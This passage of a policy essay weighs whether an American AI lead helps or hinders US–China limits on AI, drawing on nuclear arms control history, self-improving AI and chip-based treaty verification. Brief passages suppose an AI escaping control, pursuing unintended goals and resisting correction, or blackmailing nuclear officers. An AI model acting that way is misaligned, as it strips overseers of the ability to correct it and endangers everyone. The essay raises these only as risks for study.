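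Lonergan thinks both governments have real reasons to want confidence-building measures. They are competing hard, and Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", but they also worry that AI could distort decisions about nuclear weapons. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation and escalation. Confidence-building measures are easy to agree on but limited in effect because neither government has to give up its ambitions. Rivals agreed on such measures under every nuclear balance, so we can learn little from the AI dialogue about whether a lead helps or hinders agreement on limits.

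### Did the American lead bring China to the table?

Bessent claims that China would refuse to talk if it were ahead. This is plausible. In 2026 China, which was behind, kept asking for more coordination, while the United States kept declining global rules. But weaker states have often proposed restraint, from Russia under Tsar Nicholas II onwards, and a proposal commits them to little.

The timing fits the claim less well. The United States was also ahead in 2024, when the two governments held their first AI talks, and it stayed ahead as those talks lapsed and later resumed. Because its lead hardly changed, the lead cannot explain why the talks stopped and started. The alarm over Mythos and the general thaw in trade relations better explain the restart in May. If frightening evidence about AI was the main cause, the episode resembles the test ban that followed the Cuban missile crisis.

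China may also have wanted chips. The Fudan scholars expected export controls to be part of the discussion, and a country that needs something from its rival has a reason to talk, whatever it thinks about safety. The American lead may well have drawn China to the talks, but to bargain that lead down rather than to accept American rules. Chips would make a fairly good bargaining tool because the leader can stop selling them, or cut off a rented data centre overnight, whereas it cannot take back a discovery it has shared. Renting computing power to China in return for limits would give both sides something to lose. But the Commerce Department restricted overseas rentals three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so Washington does not seem to have wanted that trade.

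Bessent's reasoning that a leading China would see no point in talking also raises the question of why a leading United States should see one. His answer is that the leader gets to write the rules, whereas Trump said in September that a leader should not open up. The American record in 2026 is closer to Trump's position. The United States proposed a way to report accidents and agreed to a principle about military decisions, but Bessent stressed that the principle had nothing to do with competition. The United States did not publicly offer to limit its own frontier models or ask China to limit its models.

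Trump's stated beliefs would make such a limit hard to negotiate. Someone who thinks the United States has a 90 percent chance of winning and that the danger is a hoax would expect 85 from the illustrative race. Chinese leaders who expected to draw level and put the chance of disaster at 20 percent would expect 35. Together they would want 120 out of 100. Both the lead and Trump's disbelief in the danger contribute to this result. If he put the chance of disaster at 50 percent, he would expect only 40, and a deal would be possible even if the two sides still disagreed about who would win.

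Supporters of getting ahead first can fairly reply that nobody has tried their plan yet. Aschenbrenner wanted the offer to come once an American victory was clear, and a seven-month lead does not make it clear. But the events of 2026 do count against the view that the present lead is already enough to get China to accept American terms. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies. A limit that required China to give something up while it was still behind would be the first good evidence for Bessent's view. If Washington had to loosen its chip controls to get that limit, the result would be due partly to the American lead and partly to a willingness to reduce it.

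## Where the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI breaks

AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that could change what a lead is worth and how easily rivals such as the United States and China can bargain over it. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the Baruch Plan for lessons about AI, list several differences. Governments paid for the first nuclear weapons and controlled them, while companies develop most AI and sell it around the world. Hiroshima showed what an atomic bomb could do, but the dangers of AI are harder to picture. Missiles are easier to verify than software. Extra nuclear weapons eventually add little to a country's power, while better AI might keep adding to it.

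### How much is enough?

A country with a second-strike capability gains little from more warheads. If one Soviet strategic warhead in twenty had reached the United States after an American attack in 1972, about 128 would have arrived. If the Soviets had had 500 more warheads, hidden in violation of a limit, about 150 would have arrived, which would have made little difference to either country. Both governments could therefore accept limits and tolerate a little cheating.

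Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious levelling-off point of this kind for AI. A better model might find flaws in a rival's networks that the last one missed, and the next might design better weapons. Two countries with equal AI would each still have a reason to keep improving it, so parity would encourage restraint less than it did in 1972. A leader would also find restraint harder, because it cannot easily say that its models are already good enough to keep it safe. In 1952, by contrast, Oppenheimer's panel could argue that the United States had enough atomic bombs to risk delaying the hydrogen bomb.

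### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

AI may not need a levelling-off point of its own if nuclear weapons limit what a country can do with it. James Fearon makes this case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. Fearon argues that a country with AGI could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying its rival's weapons first or by intercepting nearly all of them in flight.

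Destroying a rival's nuclear weapons would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores, and hitting them all at about the same time. If there are 20 targets and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, it has only a 36 percent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99 percent, it has nearly one chance in five of missing at least one. Nobody can rehearse such an attack, so Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the odds of success. The defender could also add decoys to make the attack harder.

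Stopping the weapons in flight looks no easier. Missiles can change course at random, and a country facing a nearly perfect missile defence could smuggle bombs into its rival's territory, as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon notes that worry about American missile defence seems to have contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. He also points to North Korea, which has kept building nuclear weapons despite its tiny economy and American efforts to stop it.

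If Fearon is right, both sides have less to gain from winning an AI race and less to fear from losing it. In the illustrative race for a prize of 100, with a 20 percent chance of disaster, a leader with a 75 percent chance of winning expects 55 from racing, so it refuses an equal split worth 50. If nuclear weapons reduce the prize to 30, the leader expects 13 from racing and accepts an equal split worth 15. The prize would still be worth something, because Fearon thinks better AI could help a country seize territory that its rival would not risk nuclear war to defend. He mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting might matter.

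The calculation about 20 targets assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently, but a flaw in the system that carries launch orders could disable many weapons at once. Fearon answers that governments can cut these systems off from outside networks more thoroughly, and that damage to communications would probably be temporary. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge, though he thinks this is far-fetched.

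Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less confident that anyone can judge what an AI far smarter than people could do. They compare us to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but Fearon makes the good point that if we may imagine an AI with any power that physics allows, racing to build it makes no sense either, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

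Leaders also act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller points out in another chapter of the RAND collection. A government that wrongly thought its rival's AI was about to find its submarines might still attack first. Both governments must therefore accept Fearon's argument for it to help an agreement, and the country with fewer warheads has more reason to doubt it.

### A lead that grows

Unlike a missile, AI can help design its successor. It already does much of the coding at AI companies, and if it takes over more of their research, a small lead could grow. Suppose research speeds up tenfold once a company's models reach a certain level, and an American company gets there seven months before its Chinese rival. When the Chinese company reaches that level, it is still seven months behind, but the American company has since made progress that would have taken 70 months at the old rate, so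 the gap in ability is ten times as large.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that self-improvement would produce a lasting lead. They argue that returns usually diminish, that hardware and electricity would limit progress, and that rivals would begin catching up once their own systems started improving themselves. They may be right that a lead wouldn't last, but a country might do a great deal with a temporary lead of 70 months' progress.

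Agreements between equals are especially vulnerable to sudden acceleration, because the parties might not stay equal. The United States gave six months' notice before it left the ABM Treaty, which was far too little time to build a national missile defence. Six months might be long enough to get far ahead in AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China, and acknowledges that it might have this weakness. A country that still had its chips could perhaps break out of the treaty quickly, whereas one that had dismantled its chips and chip industry might need a decade or more.

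A lead that might grow makes the leader's promises less believable. But before anyone knows which country would benefit if AI progress accelerated, both might want protection against that. This is a reason to negotiate early, whether or not the two sides are level.

### Parity that nobody can see

American and Soviet negotiators argued about which weapons to count, but satellites let both sides count each other's silos. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting" and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often miss what matters. One country may also have broken into the other's military networks without the other knowing, so both could enter a crisis expecting to win.

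Poor measurement does more harm to an agreement that depends on parity than to one that starts from a large lead. Suppose each government's estimate of the gap in AI capability can be wrong by six months. Two countries that are level might each think they are six months ahead and demand better terms, or each think they are behind and rush to catch up. A three-year lead would still be obvious to both.

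In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited launchers, which they could count, without agreeing on who was stronger. An AI agreement would also need something to count, and the best candidate is the specialised chips that companies use to train and run large models.

### Counting chips

Chips resemble uranium because building dangerous AI currently requires a lot of them, and few places supply them. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants built their plan around uranium for a similar reason. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips.

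Hatz (2025) explains the limits of the comparison in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. Someone can also copy a finished model and release it, which is impossible with uranium.

Scher and colleagues describe a possible agreement based on chips. It would ban training runs that take more than 10²⁴ basic arithmetic operations (FLOP), roughly a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored building.

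If each of those 16 chips performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would reach the monitoring threshold in about two weeks but would need four years to reach the threshold for the ban. So a small hidden group of chips would not matter much at first.

Governments would need several ways of checking, because each misses something.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
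|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Where new chips go | Chips sold before tracking began |
| Timing a chip's replies | Roughly where the chip is | What the chip is doing |
| Recording a data centre's outside traffic | Evidence of how it used its chips | Work at a secret site |
| Inspectors, cameras and repeating declared work | Whether a declared site broke the rules | Work at a secret site |
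| Satellites and electricity records | Large undeclared data centres | Small ones |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Projects whose staff keep quiet |

Timing a chip's replies shows how far away it could be, because no signal travels faster than light. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as new but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive. The paper suggests that governments test such methods while enforcing export controls, before they need them for a treaty.

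Recording a data centre's traffic would help when neither side trusts the other's equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence where the data centre connects to the outside world, rather than from each chip. Inspectors would still have to work out whether the computing had followed the rules.

### What the count would miss

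Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into controlling known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They think governments could do the first two with current technology, by shutting down a data centre or halting chip production if necessary. Finding hidden chips is harder. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

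Epoch AI has located the data centres that hold about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites and used only public information, so spy agencies could surely find more. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. If those 1.12 million chips were similar to H100s, they could fill more than 100 sites close to the smallest size that satellites reliably find. Most are probably in ordinary commercial use, but an American president would want to confirm that.

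Hidden chips also become more useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, training that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²², and the 16 chips that needed four years could do it in under eight weeks. A single discovery can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was by one estimate worth about two years of ordinary progress.

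Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some AI research, which is much harder to police than missile silos. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests inspecting training runs for banned new methods, but concedes that this cannot stop work in secret data centres. Inspections would still keep those methods out of the largest data centres, where they would advance AI most.

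#### Can inspectors avoid learning too much?

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the RAND collection, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look alike, and both are used throughout the economy, so inspectors would have to see algorithms and data that reveal commercial and military secrets. By contrast, an inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware.

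Baker is more hopeful. He found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear inspection systems, though weaker ones had failed earlier, most notably in Iraq, which nearly built a bomb despite inspections. Governments usually started with a weak system and improved it. Baker thinks checking AI chips could become about as manageable as nuclear inspection if engineers develop ways to inspect the chips without exposing private data and governments start a limited system early.

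The two views are about somewhat different rules. To enforce a ban on military uses of AI, inspectors would have to know what a model is for. To enforce a limit on the size of training runs, they would need to know only how much computing took place and whether it was training, which should reveal less. But they would still need some information about what the chips are doing, and a government would have to believe that the other side has not fooled the monitors.

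A country that distrusts its rival may demand that the rival switch off its AI chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments might have to do this as a last resort, with the other side's inspectors confirming that the power was off. Both countries would then lose the use of existing models as well as the chance to train new ones. Distrust would be particularly harmful to the leader, because the country with more chips would lose more.

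A limit on computing would not produce equal AI either. A country whose training methods were three times as efficient could get as much from 10²⁴ FLOP as another country got from 3 × 10²⁴. In 1972 the United States accepted fewer missiles than the Soviet Union partly because it could put more warheads on them, and a country with better training methods might accept an equal limit on computing for a similar reason. But the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would prevent the United States from using its larger supply of chips to train bigger models, and they acknowledge that it would give up the American lead.

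### Companies with something to lose

Hughes offered to scrap 15 unfinished warships that his own government was paying for, but an American president who offered to limit AI would be bargaining with private companies' property. AI is also already a large business, whereas in the 1940s nobody knew how much atomic energy would be worth. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

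A country that leads in AI would find it harder to agree to limits, because its companies profit most from being ahead. If two countries were level, their companies would still lose money under an agreement, but each could expect its foreign rivals to face similar losses. Rendall and colleagues report that much of the lobbying for an AI race comes from the technology industry, and compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated foreign threats. Mueller adds that companies have a strong incentive to oversell AGI to investors. A rival government that believed these claims would have more reason to race or to consider sabotage.

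But companies can also find reasons to cooperate. Vaynman and Volpe argue that they might join a system of common standards to win government contracts, keep access to valuable markets, or get help with the cost of complying. These are good reasons to label military systems or follow safety rules, but much weaker reasons to stop training better models, because many of these companies exist to train them.

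### Knowledge that spreads

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition has no finish line. The race to the Moon ended when the United States landed there first, but a country that builds the best AI model still has to build the next one. Its discoveries also help its rivals. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, but the release showed other companies that the approach could succeed. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

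Rivals also copy models directly. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Rivals can also steal ideas. Hatz describes a study of Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project by the philosopher Toby Ord, who concluded that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would let key AI ideas leak.

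Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines, which depend on factories and practical skills that are hard to copy. The United States may therefore keep its lead in chips longer than its lead in models.

A country that expects to lose its lead should be more willing to trade it for an agreement, as the United States might have been in 1946 if more officials had believed Bush and Conant's forecast that its monopoly would be short. But if the follower expects to catch up cheaply, it will refuse terms that leave it behind, as Moscow did in 1964. The two leading countries may then reach parity without an agreement, and by that time they may have other competitors.

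Those competitors limit what two governments can achieve. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without restraining anyone else, another country would probably catch up with them in a couple of years. Washington and Moscow faced a similar problem with the spread of nuclear weapons, but a new nuclear power had to build its own bombs, whereas anyone with suitable computers can run a copied model. An AI limit therefore works best if it starts before a dangerous model exists.

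The same danger could give the two leading countries a common interest, however large the gap between them. Fearon worries less about one country dominating the other than about small groups using AI to make biological weapons. He thinks the United States and China might cooperate to prevent this, as the superpowers did on non-proliferation. But he expects this to be harder with AI, because wide access to the same science could bring great benefits.

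### When the leader's own AI is the danger

In 1946 the main danger of an arms race to the United States was that another country would get the bomb. A leader in AI might also lose control of its own system, which could pursue goals its makers did not intend and resist correction. The leader could be the first to face this danger, but losing control of a powerful enough system would harm everyone else too.

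The best reason to think that a country far ahead in AI might accept limits is that a disaster could destroy more than the prize. Suppose the chance of disaster is only 10 percent. If a disaster would destroy only the prize, a leader with a 90 percent chance of winning expects 76 from the illustrative race and refuses an equal split of 50. If each country would also lose 500, because the disaster would kill much of the population, the leader expects only 26 and should accept the split. The follower has even more reason to agree, since dropping out of the race would not protect it from the leader's mistake.

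The result depends on whether the leader believes the danger is real. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the risk of an AI accident is more theoretical than the risk of a nuclear explosion and can sound far-fetched. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperforms people at every task. Because AI has not destroyed a city, as the atomic bomb did in 1945, a president can find respectable experts who disagree about the danger.

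Fearon's case for nuclear deterrence offers little reassurance about AI systems that act on their own, and he says he has no considered view on them. Nuclear weapons deter governments because governments fear losing their cities, but an AI that had escaped human control might not care whether cities were destroyed.

Rendall and colleagues think the United States and China could at least do safety research together, because whoever builds superintelligence first would then know more about controlling it. Neither country would have to give up its place in the race. But the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz describes, studied American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China and found that sharing complex safety technology takes a lot of trust because each side risks exposing secrets. Safety research can also make models more useful, so whoever is ahead may be reluctant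 to share all of it.

### What reviews of the analogy conclude

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Most of the writers recognise large differences between the two technologies, and many doubt that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would work. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it provides a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry and examples of failed policies to avoid, and because it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses depends on AI and nuclear weapons being alike. But a prediction about how one side's lead affects bargaining over AI does depend on similarities that matter for bargaining, and several of those are weak.

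Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, think the comparison raises false expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular industries. But Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks nuclear-style controls might suit AI if it is very dangerous, takes large resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical equipment that governments can monitor. Training frontier AI models meets the last two conditions today, but it may stop meeting them if the necessary computing keeps getting cheaper.

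Hatz also summarizes a RAND study in which Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) compare the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They argue that Moscow rejected the plan because it seemed to preserve American dominance, and that the later treaty became possible only once each superpower could badly hurt the other. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of "AI stability" and see the benefits of restraint.

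One proposed condition for the Non-Proliferation Treaty is mutual vulnerability, which is different from parity. It fits the history better than parity does, since the superpowers began exploring the treaty while the United States was still far ahead. For AI, stability might mean that the United States and China could each sabotage the other's most dangerous projects, that nuclear weapons still protected both countries, or that neither would train a model it could not control. Each definition would lead to a different treaty, and the two governments have not publicly agreed on any of them.

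Boudreaux and colleagues may ask for too much if they mean that both governments must hold the same theory. The ABM Treaty did not need this, because each side had its own reason to limit missile defences. The United States and China might likewise have different reasons for agreeing to limit training runs, but they would still have to agree on what to count and how to check it.
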